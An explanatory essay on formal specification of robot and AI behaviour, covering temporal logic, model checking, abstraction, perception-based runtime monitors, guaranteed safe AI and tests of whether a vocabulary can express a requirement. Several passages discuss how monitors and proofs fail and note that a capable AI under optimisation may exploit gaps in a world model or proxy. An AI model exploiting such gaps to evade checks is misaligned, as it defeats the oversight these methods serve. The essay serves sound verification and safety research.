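# Choosing the abstraction level of machine-checkable specifications for AI behaviour

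## What a machine-checkable specification is and what abstraction does to it

A specification states what a system must and must not do. It is machine-checkable if a program can compare it with the system's behaviour and return a verdict without a human judge. "The robot should be careful around people" is not machine-checkable, but "The robot is never in a forbidden zone" is, once somebody has defined the zone and how the program obtains the robot's position. Whoever writes a specification also chooses its abstraction level, which is how much detail about the world it includes. If it includes too much, no computer can finish the check, and if it includes too little, the check flags harmless behaviour or passes behaviour that the author meant to forbid.

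The methods come from the verification of ordinary programs and circuits. *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) models a system as a set of states, an initial state and a relation that lists which state may follow which. Pnueli's examples were all computer programs, but he included programs that drive robots among the systems the model fits, provided they change in discrete steps. In *Model Checking*, their 2007 Turing Award lecture, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis date automatic checking of such models to the early 1980s, when Clarke and Emerson developed it in the United States and Sifakis developed it independently in France. Roboticists later applied the methods to controllers without learned parts and then to controllers that consist of trained neural networks, as *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes.

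### States, traces and predicates

A state describes the system at one moment, in as much detail as the model includes. For example, a robot might move around a ring of eight stations, numbered 0 to 7. It starts at station 0 and moves forward two stations at each step, so it returns to 0 after 6. The rule is that it must never be at station 5. The model has eight states, one per station, and a transition from each station to the one two places further on. The robot cycles through 0, 2, 4 and 6 forever, so it never breaks the rule. This answer is easy to see, which makes the example a good test case, since a method that reaches a different answer must have lost information.

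The sequence 0, 2, 4, 6, 0 and so on is a trace. A trace is the sequence of states, actions and observations that one run of a system produces, though authors often keep only the part they need. Manganaris and colleagues treat a behaviour as a sequence of states, while *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) treats a trace as a sequence of observations. The two definitions agree only if the sensors are perfect.

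Specifications are built from predicates and rarely mention whole states. A predicate is a yes-or-no statement about a state or event, such as "the robot is at station 5". Logicians call predicates atomic propositions because they do not break down into simpler statements. A predicate can also describe the robot's surroundings. For example, "there is a cup on the table" becomes false when a person takes the cup away, wherever the robot is. A labelling function takes a state and returns the set of predicates that hold in it. It may be a formula, a few lines of code or a neural network that processes camera images. A predicate's grounding is the link between the predicate and the states or observations it is supposed to describe.

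Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, give the example of a robot on an office floor with a kitchen, a lab, a charger and a wifi router of limited range. As the robot leaves its charger and drives to the kitchen, its labels are {lab, charger, wifi}, then {lab, wifi}, then {kitchen, wifi}. The labels omit its exact position and speed. They point out that the labelling function partitions the robot's states by grouping together all states with the same labels. An author who chooses a list of predicates has therefore chosen an abstraction, even if nobody builds a model.

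There is a similar choice about when to record labels. Tumova and colleagues record a new set whenever the labels change, and mention sampling them at fixed intervals as an alternative. If a robot leaves wifi range and returns between two samples, its record violates the rule "always within range" under the first method but not under the second.

A specification needs a temporal logic to describe traces. A temporal logic is a formal language that adds words for time to "and", "or" and "not". Three of the words for time are used most.

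- *Always p* holds at a point in the trace if p holds there and at every later point. The robot's rule has this form: always, not at station 5.
- *Eventually p* holds if p holds at that point or at some later one. The robot is eventually at station 6, which it reaches on its third step.
- *p until q* holds if q holds at that point or at some later one, and p holds at every point before q does. The robot is at a station below 4 until it is at station 4.

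The last definition requires the awaited event to happen, which the English word "until" often does not. Someone who obeys the order "wait here until I call" has done nothing wrong if the call never comes, but the formula "waiting until called" is then false. The other two operators can be defined using "until". "Eventually q" is "true until q", and "always p" means that "not p" never happens. Operators can also be nested, so Pnueli's requirement that an operating system grant every request at some later time becomes "always, if there is a request, then eventually there is a grant".

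This family of formulas is called linear temporal logic. The related signal temporal logic builds its predicates from measured quantities and thresholds ("the distance to the nearest obstacle is at least one metre") and attaches time limits to the operators, so the specification's author chooses numbers as well as words.

### Searching every behaviour

Model checking automatically searches all behaviours of a model for one that breaks a specification. If the search finds one, it returns it as a counterexample, a concrete trace that an engineer can read. If it finds none, the specification holds for the model. *Model Checking* (Clarke and Lerda, 2007) illustrates this with an alarm clock that has four states: off, on, ringing and snoozed. The specification is that the clock cannot reach "snoozed" without having rung. The model has a transition from ringing to snoozed but none from on to snoozed,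 and a search of all paths shows that every path to "snoozed" passes through "ringing". Tests could only have shown that no exception had been found so far. A runtime monitor, the other common kind of checker, needs less computation because it evaluates only the current run, but it cannot show whether other runs satisfy the specification.

The search can cover infinitely long behaviours because a finite model must eventually return to a state it has already visited. In the robot example, the search visits 0, 2, 4 and 6, reaches 0 again and stops. Realistic models are harder to search because they have so many states. A model with n yes-or-no variables has 2^n states, since each new variable doubles the count, and n components with m states each can have m^n states between them. Even details that have no bearing on whether the robot reaches station 5 add states. If each station has a door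 that is open or shut and a shelf that is full or empty, the robot model's eight states become 8 × 2^16, or 524,288. Adding a lamp that is on or off to each station raises the total to more than 134 million.

This growth is the state explosion problem. In the Turing lecture, Emerson considers plain enumeration adequate for systems of roughly a million states, about as many as twenty yes-or-no variables can produce. Doubling the hardware's capacity makes room for only one more variable. Checkers that represent whole sets of states by compact formulas have handled designs with more than 10^20 states and, after improvements, more than 10^120. But these techniques depend on regularities in the design, and Clarke notes in the same lecture that the explosion is unavoidable in the worst case.

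### Grouping states

The other remedy is to discard detail before the search begins. An abstraction is a mapping that groups many detailed states into one abstract state, called their image. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis set three conditions for such a mapping. The detailed system's initial state must map to the abstract initial state. Wherever the detailed system can move from s to t, the abstract system must be able to move from the image of s to the image of t. A detailed state must agree with its image on every predicate kept in the abstract model.

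Under these conditions every run of the detailed system has a counterpart in the abstract one. The abstract model may also have runs that correspond to no real run, which makes it an over-approximation. If a requirement on all runs, such as "always, not at station 5", holds in the abstract model, it also holds in the real system, because any real run that broke it would have a counterpart that broke it in the abstract model. Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, proved this for a large class of formulas and used it to verify a processor circuit with more than 10^1300 reachable states.

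Failure in the abstract model proves much less, because the run that violates the property may be one that the abstraction added. Clarke, Grumberg and Long describe a "delicate balance" between keeping enough information to prove the property and discarding enough to keep the computation manageable. They also describe exact abstractions, in which a property holds in the abstract model if and only if it holds in the detailed one. In their experience, exactness allows so little simplification that it seldom helps.

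The eight-station robot is a minimal example of this effect. If we describe it with only two predicates, "low" for stations 0 to 3 and "high" for stations 4 to 7, the move from 0 to 2 becomes low to low, 2 to 4 becomes low to high, 4 to 6 becomes high to high, and 6 to 0 becomes high to low. The abstract model has two states with every possible transition between them, and it omits the doors, shelves and lamps. The abstract robot can stay low forever, whereas the real one leaves the low stations on its second step, so "eventually high" is true of the real robot but false in the abstract model. The run that stays low is a spurious counterexample, which refinement aims to remove by splitting abstract states.

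### From the world to the verdict

So far we have assumed that the labels are correct. In a working system, sensors turn the state of the world into an observation, a labelling function turns the observation into predicates, and a formula turns the sequence of predicates into a verdict. Any of these steps can introduce an error. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor et al., 2026) sets out the steps for robots that work from camera images. A function maps true states to images, and a pretrained network maps each image to a vector, a list of numbers. A predicate holds if that vector is close enough to the vectors of reference images that an engineer supplied.

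An error can enter between the world and the observation. The monitors in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) receive only the history of observations, not the physical state, as is normal outside a simulator. If a worn position sensor gives 4 when the robot is at 5, the verdict will be wrong even if the rest of the chain works flawlessly.

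The labelling function, which maps observations to predicates, may itself make mistakes. *LogSTOP* (Khare, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the true labelling function, which nobody has in practice, from the detectors used in its place. A detector gives each video frame a score, and the predicate "there is a car" counts as true if the score is above a threshold, usually 0.5. A partly hidden car can score very low for a few frames, so "always a car" fails even though the car was there throughout the video.

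Whether a monitor detects a violation depends as much on the threshold as on the detector. In an example from Kapoor and colleagues, the specification is that a gripper never grasps an object, and "not grasped" holds while the image is within a distance of 0.409 from the nearest reference picture. Four successive frames are at distances of 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The gripper takes hold in the last frame, which exceeds the threshold, so the monitor correctly raises an alert. With a threshold of 0.43, all four frames would have passed.

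The formula determines the verdict from the predicates, and it may not express what its author intended. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a system that translates English into temporal logic and then filters out formulas that do not parse, that no trace can satisfy or that every trace satisfies. The filter caught 28.4% of the wrong formulas. The other 71.6% were well-formed and non-trivial but differed in meaning from the reference formula. In a sample of 100 that the researchers examined by hand, 28% had the wrong temporal operator, for example "until", which requires its second condition to hold eventually, in place of a variant that does not.

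A check run on a model of the system before deployment can also mislead if the model doesn't match the system. Sifakis argues in the Turing lecture that model and system should be connected by a relation that can be checked, so that any property that holds for the model also holds for the system. He adds that, at the time of the lecture, nobody could build such models for hardware and software together in as much detail as for hardware alone.

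Kapoor and colleagues call a monitor semantically correct if its verdicts match those it would reach from the true states. This is a demanding standard for the first two links, but it does not test whether the formula is right, so a monitor can meet it while enforcing a rule that nobody wanted.

### Checkable and faithful

A specification should be both checkable and faithful. It is checkable if a program can test a system against it with reasonable resources. It is faithful if it accepts and rejects the behaviours its author meant it to. An unfaithful specification produces false alarms, where it flags acceptable behaviour, or misses, where it lets unacceptable behaviour pass.

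To see how the two demands differ, we can compare the robot with a second one that follows the same law of motion and starts at station 1.

| Step | First robot: station | First robot: low/high | Second robot: station | Second robot: low/high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | low | 1 | low |
| 1 | 2 | low | 3 | low |
| 2 | 4 | high | 5 | high |
| 3 | 6 | high | 7 | high |

The second robot enters the forbidden station on its second step. In the exact vocabulary, the rule "always, not at station 5" correctly clears the first robot and flags the second. In the low/high vocabulary, the cautious substitute is "always low", which flags both robots and so raises a false alarm for the first. Dropping the restriction on high stations clears both robots and misses the second one's violation. Checking two abstract states takes almost no computation, but each of these substitutes gives the wrong verdict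 for one robot.

With eight states, the exact vocabulary is the obvious choice. In real systems it takes more computing time, and somebody also has to ground each predicate in sensor data. A single light barrier might be enough to separate low from high, while recognising station 5 takes a sensor that can tell it from station 4. Kapoor and colleagues observe that when a specification needs a new concept, such as a gripper "dropping" an object, engineers may have to add or extend a perception module, which brings its own brittleness and calibration errors. A finer vocabulary that is more faithful on paper can therefore be less faithful when its predicates are evaluated from camera images.

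Where expressive power and efficiency conflict, Emerson's Turing lecture leans towards expressive power, because an efficient logic is of no use if it cannot state the properties an engineer needs. In practice the pressure is towards checkability, because its failures are easy to notice when the program runs out of memory or does not finish. Sifakis draws a related contrast. A decision procedure can establish automatically that some system could satisfy the requirements, but there was no agreed definition of what it means for requirements to leave out nothing important, let alone a test for it. No program has access to what the author meant, so an unfaithful specification can pass every automatic check and go into service.

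## Choosing which part of the system the specification constrains

Whoever writes a specification has to decide what its predicates will be about before choosing them. In a car with automatic emergency braking, for example, a camera photographs the road, a neural network turns each photograph into a list of detected objects, and a controller applies the brakes if one of them is too near. A requirement can concern the network alone ("if the photograph shows a pedestrian, the output is 'pedestrian'"). It can concern the closed loop, in which the car perceives, acts, changes the world and perceives again ("while moving, the car stays at least two metres from every object"). Or it can concern the outcome ("nobody is hurt").

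Checking the network requires only the network itself. Checking the closed loop also requires a model of the car and the road, and checking the outcome requires a model of how people get injured and a definition of harm. Moving the requirement from the network towards the outcome brings it closer to what its author wants, but checking it then requires an accurate description of more of the world.

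### Specifying the network

A trained network is a fixed mathematical function, so a verifier can prove statements about how its output depends on its input. A common example is robustness, which can mean that changing each pixel of a given photograph by up to two brightness levels never alters the label. Robustness matters because, as Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) point out in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, classifiers can err after alterations too slight for a person to notice. Specifying it also requires no model of traffic. But a network that labels every photograph "empty road" is perfectly robust, because the specification compares the network's outputs only with one another, not with what is on the street.

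To compare them with the street, the author would have to define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. A colour photograph of 1,000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million numbers, each with 256 possible values. The definition would have to sort all 256^1,800,000 possible photographs into those that show a pedestrian and those that do not, including photographs of people half hidden by parked cars and people on billboards. Seshia and colleagues consider specifications of this kind hard to write and perhaps impossible for some tasks. Developers usually use a set of labelled photographs instead, which specifies the right answer only for those photographs.

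### Specifying the closed loop

Seshia and colleagues propose to place the requirement on the whole car instead, and to check it against a model of the car's environment. For example, the requirement that a moving car keep a minimum distance from every object can be stated without referring to any learned component, and they expect it to be straightforward to write. Seshia's group later used emergency braking to illustrate how to derive a requirement on the network from one on the whole car.

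Suppose the car travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared and needs 0.2 seconds between taking a photograph and braking. It covers 3 metres before the brakes act and 15²/(2 × 7.5) = 15 metres while braking. With the two-metre margin, the network must report a stationary object in the lane by the time it is 20 metres away. If the camera has a range of 50 metres and takes ten photographs a second, the car moves 1.5 metres between photographs. It therefore takes 21 photographs as the distance falls from 50 to 20 metres, and the network needs to detect the object in only one of them.

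Accuracy per photograph is therefore a poor guide to safety. A network that misses objects in half of all photographs, independently and at random, would miss the same object 21 times in a row about once in two million approaches. But a 99% accurate network would still run into a cyclist in dark clothing if it never detects cyclists dressed that way.

This sharper requirement means the specification's author must also describe the road. The calculation assumes working brakes, dry tarmac, a stationary object, and that nothing enters the lane less than 20 metres ahead. If the environment model allows a child to step out at 12 metres, the verifier returns a collision that no network could have prevented. If the model allows anything to appear anywhere, the verifier returns collisions for every possible car. Seshia and colleagues expect this problem in city traffic, where over-approximation would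 produce so many spurious bug reports that the check would be useless. They prefer to derive assumptions from the car's design that are sufficient for the requirement, and have the car monitor them as it drives. At 10 metres per second the same car needs only 10.7 metres to stop, so it could slow down beside a row of parked cars, and the guarantee would then cover a child stepping out 12 metres ahead.

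The monitor brings back part of the original difficulty, because it must estimate distances from sensors. (For an AI agent that works through software, the comparable boundary is the tool call, which a program can inspect before it takes effect.)

A proof also does not show that the distance requirement is the right one. A car that never moves satisfies it, and so does a car that brakes hard for a plastic bag and surprises the driver behind. If the author makes an exception for litter, or adds that the car must give way to people waiting at a crossing, the author has to use "pedestrian" as a predicate again, this time in the top-level requirement. Moving the requirement outwards avoids a concept that is hard to define only as long as distances and speeds can express everything the author wants.

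### Taking inner specifications out of what must be trusted

Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist who builds verified systems, recommends the same outward move for a different reason. His essay *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* (2026) is about how many specifications people have to get right. A proof helps only if it proves the right theorem, and a complete proof of the wrong one may leave its users worse off by giving them a false sense of security.

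This concern has grown as proofs have become easier to produce. Verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel, took about twenty person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *Pre-QED* (2026) concludes that the dominant risk now lies in what the theorem states. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved, identifies a correct proof of a wrong specification as the remaining risk and relies on a human to review the specification.

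Chlipala starts from the fact that software relies on a compiler to translate it into machine instructions and a processor to execute them. Each boundary between these layers has its own specification. The definition of a popular programming language can fill a book, while the requirement on a small but important program fits on a page, and an error in the language definition can invalidate the proof that the program meets its requirement. Suppose a program reads the 101st element of a list of 100. The program's proof assumes that the language returns a safe default value, but the compiler's proof treats the read as undefined, which allows the compiler to do anything afterwards, including deleting the program's safety checks. The combination is unsafe even though both proofs are correct.

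Chlipala argues that adding layers need not make things worse if engineers prove all the layers together in one proof system. Let M be the definition of the language and T the one-page requirement. If the compiler and processor satisfy M, and the program satisfies T on any platform that satisfies M, then the program satisfies T on this processor. The conclusion doesn't mention M. If M includes a guarantee that the compiler doesn't provide, the compiler's proof fails, and if M lacks a guarantee that the program needs, the program's proof fails. M may still contain mistakes, but they don't affect whether the program satisfies T. An auditor therefore has to read only T and the description of the hardware at the bottom.

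Chlipala's own projects show that this is feasible for small systems. A single proof covers all the digital parts of a light bulb controlled over the internet, including the processor. The proof for a later garage-door opener covers only the software, but it adds a cryptographic protocol that lets only the owner open the door.

In the braking example, M would be "the network reports every object in the lane by 20 metres" and T the two-metre distance. If each step were proved, nobody would have to trust M. But a proof of M has to start from a description of how streets, light and lenses produce photographs, and that description would still have to be trusted because it is at the bottom of the stack. In the light bulb example, the bottom layer is the meaning of a hardware description language, which people can define exactly because, unlike the street scene, they designed it. Chlipala defers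 uncertain and adversarial platforms to a later essay, and in *subversion resistance for free from formal verification* he is reassuring about learned components only when they are implementation details that the specification does not mention.

### When a simpler top-level property exists

Compilers are the most favourable case, because the source program already defines what the compiled program should do. Both must produce the same outputs from the same inputs, and this requirement does not change however elaborate the compiler becomes. Chlipala's *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* adds that a compiler proved correct can compile its own successor, and that by induction the guarantee extends to any number of generations.

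A property can also be short if it leaves out what the program is for. In *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, Chlipala distinguishes functional correctness, which states exactly what a library should compute, from isolation, which states only that it does not interfere with other components. Memory safety, the rule that a program touches only the memory it has been given, is an isolation property and applies to a video player as well as to a calculator. Anthropic's proofs are similarly general, showing, for instance, that a test program built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. *Pre-QED* warns that people easily overread such results, and that a "verified" label on a whole library creates false assurance if the theorem covers only one sequence of calls to it.

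But even a coarse property can have wide consequences. Chlipala imagines an internet service that adds positive numbers and is required only to output positive numbers. An attacker who could inject and run arbitrary code could make the service return zero. A proof of the requirement therefore rules out every such attack, including ones nobody has invented yet, even though the requirement doesn't mention attacks. This reasoning applies only to attacks that give the attacker complete control. The specification would still permit an attack that could only change one positive sum into another. Similarly, "never exceed the credit-card limit" rules out a total takeover of a shopping agent but allows the agent to buy the wrong shoes.

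The compiler example also shows that a short property such as "same inputs, same outputs" can fail to rule out leaks of secrets. If a specification lets an email server list an employee's messages in any order, the order may depend on the contents of the boss's inbox, and the employee can learn something from it. Even if the specification fixes the order, the time the server takes to reply may depend on the same secret. The problem is harder for a compiler, because its specification must leave room for new optimisations. Chlipala suggests defining a set of safe, fully determined behaviours and letting the system choose one, without letting secrets influence the choice. The resulting specification is longer, and its author has to think of timing when writing it.

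Panchekha, who works on formal specifications of web page layout, considers a program with a single end-to-end specification an unusual special case and thinks most programs have many specifications on different levels. A web page has to look right as well as function, and no input defines "looks right" the way a source program defines a compiler's output. A simpler outer property seems to exist where something outside the system already fixes the correct answer, or where a failure shows up in a measurable quantity, but neither condition usually holds for a chatbot that gives advice.

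### Specifying outcomes

The most ambitious proposal for such systems is guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines it by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on such a bound as computing time increases. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that without a world model, one can verify only how outputs depend on inputs, whereas people usually care about the effects of those outputs.

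The proposal requires a world model with only enough detail to express the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from none at all, through simulators learned from data and causal models that experts have audited, up to models proved to be sound abstractions of physical law. They also rank specifications, up to a complete encoding of everything humans might want. A logical formula whose predicates are neural networks, much like the camera-based monitors described earlier, falls near the middle of that scale.

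Harm is difficult to place on that scale. Whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn against measurable stand-ins for harm. A stand-in may track harm well in ordinary circumstances but stop tracking it once a capable system optimises for it, which is an instance of Goodhart's law. Harm is easier to specify for narrow tasks. For example, the specification for a medical research AI could limit how dangerous the molecules it identifies may be.

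Critics object to the whole approach. A commenter in the online discussion *is anyone working on formally verified ai toolchains* argues that safety properties cannot be proved because they are about the world, while proofs are about mathematical objects. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds separates properties, meaning what should always or never be true, from the specifications that might ensure them. On this view, one can prove that a system meets its specification and still lack the property. Advocates concede part of this. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, by a supporter of the methods, says that a proof closes the gap between specification and implementation, but that attacks can still exploit the gap between the world and the specification. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) likewise argues that systems containing agents should have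 a safety proof before deployment, but that the risk then moves to the proof's assumptions. If the formal description is inadequate, the deployed system may be unsafe even when the program is safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues' first reply is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. The formula is correct, but it requires a very small ε when there are many steps. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour, so an ε of one in a million guarantees only about a 96.5% probability of safety over that hour. To bring the hourly risk down to one in a million, ε would have to be below three in a hundred billion, and the formula doesn't show how to establish that it is.

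They also argue that an AI system powerful enough to be dangerous must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This does not quite follow, because a planner needs good predictions along its chosen route and can correct itself on the way, while a verifier has to cover everything the system might do. People must also be able to audit the verifier's model, and the paper itself calls it dubious to presuppose a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate. It proposes instead to allow a set of possible behaviours for each person and verify the system against all of them. According to Seshia's earlier paper, this kind of over-approximation could overwhelm the engineer with spurious reports.

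A stronger reply is that every strategy for making AI safe, including testing, relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. A million safe test miles are weak evidence of future safety if human drivers become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them. Dalrymple and colleagues also cite bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade, even though no engineer models a bridge atom by atom. The comparison is limited because nobody searches for the one load that a bridge's engineer overlooked, while an attacker, or a capable AI system under optimisation, may well find a similar gap in a world model.

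### Dividing a continuous world into cells

Part of the dispute is whether a coarse description of a continuous world can give reliable bounds. Sceptics regard formal models of physical systems as rough approximations that hold for short periods. Dalrymple and colleagues rely on sound abstractions, which over-approximate the real system by allowing every step it can take.

The braking car shows how this loses precision. Suppose the road is divided into five-metre cells and the car advances 1.5 metres per step. A car that starts in cell 0 finishes the step in cell 0 or cell 1, depending on its exact position, so a sound abstraction allows both. After ten steps the real car has moved 15 metres, while the abstract car may be anywhere from cell 0 to cell 10. The bound is correct but so loose that the verifier will report collisions with objects the car cannot have reached.

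Resetting the car to the centre of its cell before each move can make an unsafe car look safe. From 2.5 metres the car moves to 4 metres, which is still in cell 0, so the program puts it back at 2.5. The abstract car never leaves cell 0, so a verifier can prove that it never hits anything further down the road, even though the real car keeps moving forward.

A model with coarse cells therefore gives a sound bound if it keeps every possible successor, but hides error if it keeps only one representative. Because its bound is loose, the model with two successors remains sound at any constant speed from 0 to 50 metres per second, even if the speed was estimated wrongly. It is unsound for a car that rolls backwards, because it omits that move. Smaller cells tighten the bound but require more states, and ranges of probabilities can replace the list of successors, though neither change adds a movement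 that the author left out.

ARIA, the British research agency behind the Safeguarded AI programme, has broadened one part of the programme "beyond sound bounds" to include estimates with only asymptotic guarantees, provided that they incorporate adversarial training. Such an estimate approaches the correct value as computing time grows, but the guarantee doesn't limit the error when someone has to stop the computation and decide whether to deploy the system.

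## Testing whether a vocabulary can express the requirement

The two robots compared earlier, which started at stations 0 and 1, left the same record in the low/high vocabulary: low, low, high, high. Only the second broke the rule against station 5. No formula built from "low" and "high" can flag the second robot and clear the first, because its verdict depends only on the record. An author can look for such pairs before writing any formula, and a single pair is enough to show that the vocabulary cannot express the requirement. Sakçak, Shell and O'Kane (2025), in *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks*, turn this observation into a general criterion.

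### The criterion

Their model of a robot lists, for each state and action, which states may follow and which observations the robot may receive on the way. A complete trace is an endless sequence of states, actions and observations that fits these lists. A task, T, is a set of complete traces. For a prohibition, T contains the traces that obey it. A condenser is a function that discards some of the detail in a complete trace. One condenser keeps only the states, another only the actions and observations, and a third might replace each station with "low" or "high".

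If c is the condenser, c(T) is the set of records that permitted traces leave behind, and c⁻¹(c(T)) is the set of all possible traces that leave one of those records. The second set always includes T. Sakçak and colleagues call the task well-posed under c, or posable, if

c⁻¹(c(T)) = T,

which means that going to the records and back picks up no extra traces. Any extra trace would be a forbidden one with the same record as a permitted one.

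Only traces that the system can produce count. If every move is exactly two stations, the robot that starts at station 0 has just one trace, which never reaches station 5. The low/high vocabulary passes the test trivially, and so would a vocabulary with no predicates at all. Now suppose that a worn wheel makes some moves slip, so that the robot advances one station instead of two. Two of its possible traces are:

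| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trace | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Second trace | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Label of both | low | low | low | high | high | low | low | high |

From step 3, each robot repeats a cycle of four stations, so their labels match forever, but only the first robot breaks the rule. With the same rule and labels as before, the vocabulary fails only because the robot can now do more.

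The test is only as reliable as its model of the system. For example, a pass on a model that leaves out slipping is not evidence about a robot with a worn wheel. If the model over-approximates the robot, meaning that it allows everything the robot can do and possibly more, a pass also holds for the real robot, but a failure may come from behaviour the real robot can't produce.

How the labels are recorded matters too. If a logger adds an entry only when the label changes, every run of the worn robot produces the same record of low, high, low, high and so on, which means no rule in that vocabulary could tell one run from another.

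### Searching for two runs that look the same

A program can search for a bad pair by running two copies of the model side by side, without listing every infinite trace. For the worn robot, it tracks each copy's station and whether the first copy has visited station 5. Both copies start at 0, and the program considers only joint moves that give them the same label and keep the second copy away from station 5. If it finds a loop that the copies can repeat forever after the first has visited station 5, it has found two traces with the same record and opposite verdicts. Here it finds (0,0), (2,2), (3,3), (5,4), (7,6), (1,0), (3,2) and then (5,4) again. If it checks all the combinations (at most 56) and finds no such loop, the vocabulary passes.

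This construction comes from fault diagnosis, where engineers want to know whether a machine's outputs will reveal a hidden fault. *A unified concurrent-composition method to state/event inference and concealment in discrete-event systems* (Zhang, 2021) pairs all runs that produce the same outputs. The two copies of the model move together when an event produces an output and separately when it produces none, so the method also works for loggers that record only changes. The search takes polynomial time, but a model with n states has n² pairs. The robot with doors and shelves has 524,288 states, so it would have about 275 billion pairs. It is better to remove the doors and shelves first, since they affect neither the movement nor the labels.

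Zhao, Yin and Li (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Verification of Observational Properties for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems*, write the same test as a formula. For every two traces, if the first eventually contains a fault and the two always give the same observation, then the second eventually contains a fault as well. In the robot example, the fault is being at station 5. The formula is written in HyperLTL, an extension of ordinary temporal logic, because it compares two traces and an ordinary temporal formula describes only one at a time. Pacheco (2026), in *OmegaHyper*, notes that standard model checkers can handle such properties if given the side-by-side model. Pacheco's own checker accepts the formula directly and prints a violating pair of traces, each with a finite beginning and a repeating loop.

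Because the criterion compares whole traces, a vocabulary can pass even though the evidence of a violation arrives late. Zhao and colleagues prove that in a finite model with no bad pair, the observer can be certain of any fault within a fixed number of observations after it occurs. In one of their examples, a certain symbol appears only after a fault, so an observer who sees it knows at once that a fault has occurred. But nobody could have predicted the fault, because until then a faulty run and a harmless run had produced the same output. Such a vocabulary is good enough for an audit, but not for a monitor that must intervene before the fault.

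### States, observations and knowledge

"At station 5" can mean that the robot is there, that a sensor reports it there, or that it might be there, given the robot's information. Sakçak and colleagues compare these three kinds of vocabulary and show that they can define different tasks.

Predicates about true states suit requirements about the world, but the robot may be unable to evaluate them. In one of the paper's examples, a robot without sensors starts in an unknown cell of a ten-cell corridor and has to visit the leftmost cell. If it always moves right, it succeeds if it started in the leftmost cell but fails if it started one cell further along. The record of its actions is the same in both cases, so the task can be expressed in terms of states but not in terms of actions and observations.

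The reverse can also happen. Suppose the robot has a sensor that measures the distance to the left-hand wall but sometimes adds a minus sign, and the task is to get at least one negative reading, perhaps so a technician can confirm the defect. The readings show whether the robot has done this, but its path does not, because the same path could produce all positive readings or some negative ones.

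Predicates about knowledge refer to the set of states the robot might be in. A program updates this set by finding every state that the latest action could lead to from the previously possible states, then dropping those that contradict the latest observation. For the worn robot with a low/high sensor, the set starts as {0}. It becomes {1, 2} after a low reading, {2, 3} after a second low reading, and {4, 5} after a high reading that follows.

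Some requirements are explicitly about knowledge. A robot that navigates by landmarks may have to work out its position and never lose it again ("eventually always localised"), or it may only have to keep recovering its position after losing it ("always eventually localised"). In another of the paper's examples, a robot starts in one of two opposite corners of a half-lit room that looks the same from both, and must find out which side it is on. Its light sensor reports "light", "dark" or "indeterminate", and a reading of "light" or "dark" identifies the side. But the sensor can return "indeterminate" anywhere, so the robot's path alone doesn't show whether it found out.

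| Task | True states | Actions and observations | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the leftmost cell, with no sensor | yes | no | no |
| Obtain a reading with the wrong sign | no | yes | no |
| Find out which side of the room one is on | no | yes | yes |
| Keep returning to a goal, with a detector for the goal | yes | yes | yes |

Any requirement that can be expressed in terms of knowledge can also be expressed in terms of actions and observations, because a program can compute the knowledge from the actions and observations. The same holds for any two vocabularies where the record in one can be computed from the record in the other. True states and observations can't be ordered this way, because a robot usually cannot compute its state from its observations, and its state does not determine what it observed.

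A task that can be posed both in states and in actions and observations cannot always be posed in knowledge, although Sakçak and colleagues state that it can. For example, a robot without sensors starts in room A or room B. Straight corridors lead from A to C and from B to D, crossing corridors lead from A to D and from B to C, and the robot stays wherever it arrives. Its task is to take a straight corridor. Either the sequence of rooms or the robot's action shows whether it did, but whichever corridor it takes, it then knows only that it is in C or D. The paper's proof sketch combines the states of one trace with the actions of another and assumes that the result is a possible trace, but in this example it is not. An author who wants to use knowledge predicates should therefore run the pair search on them separately.

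Sakçak and colleagues warn that a formula about states can look exactly like a formula about knowledge. For example, if "Always, not at station 5" refers to true states, it permits the worn robot's run 0, 2, 4, 6, in which no move slips. If it means that station 5 must never be among the robot's possible positions, it rejects every run, including that one. In that run, the readings low, low, high show that the robot is at station 4, but after the next high reading it could be at 5 or 6. The low reading that follows rules out 5, but the formula is already false by then.

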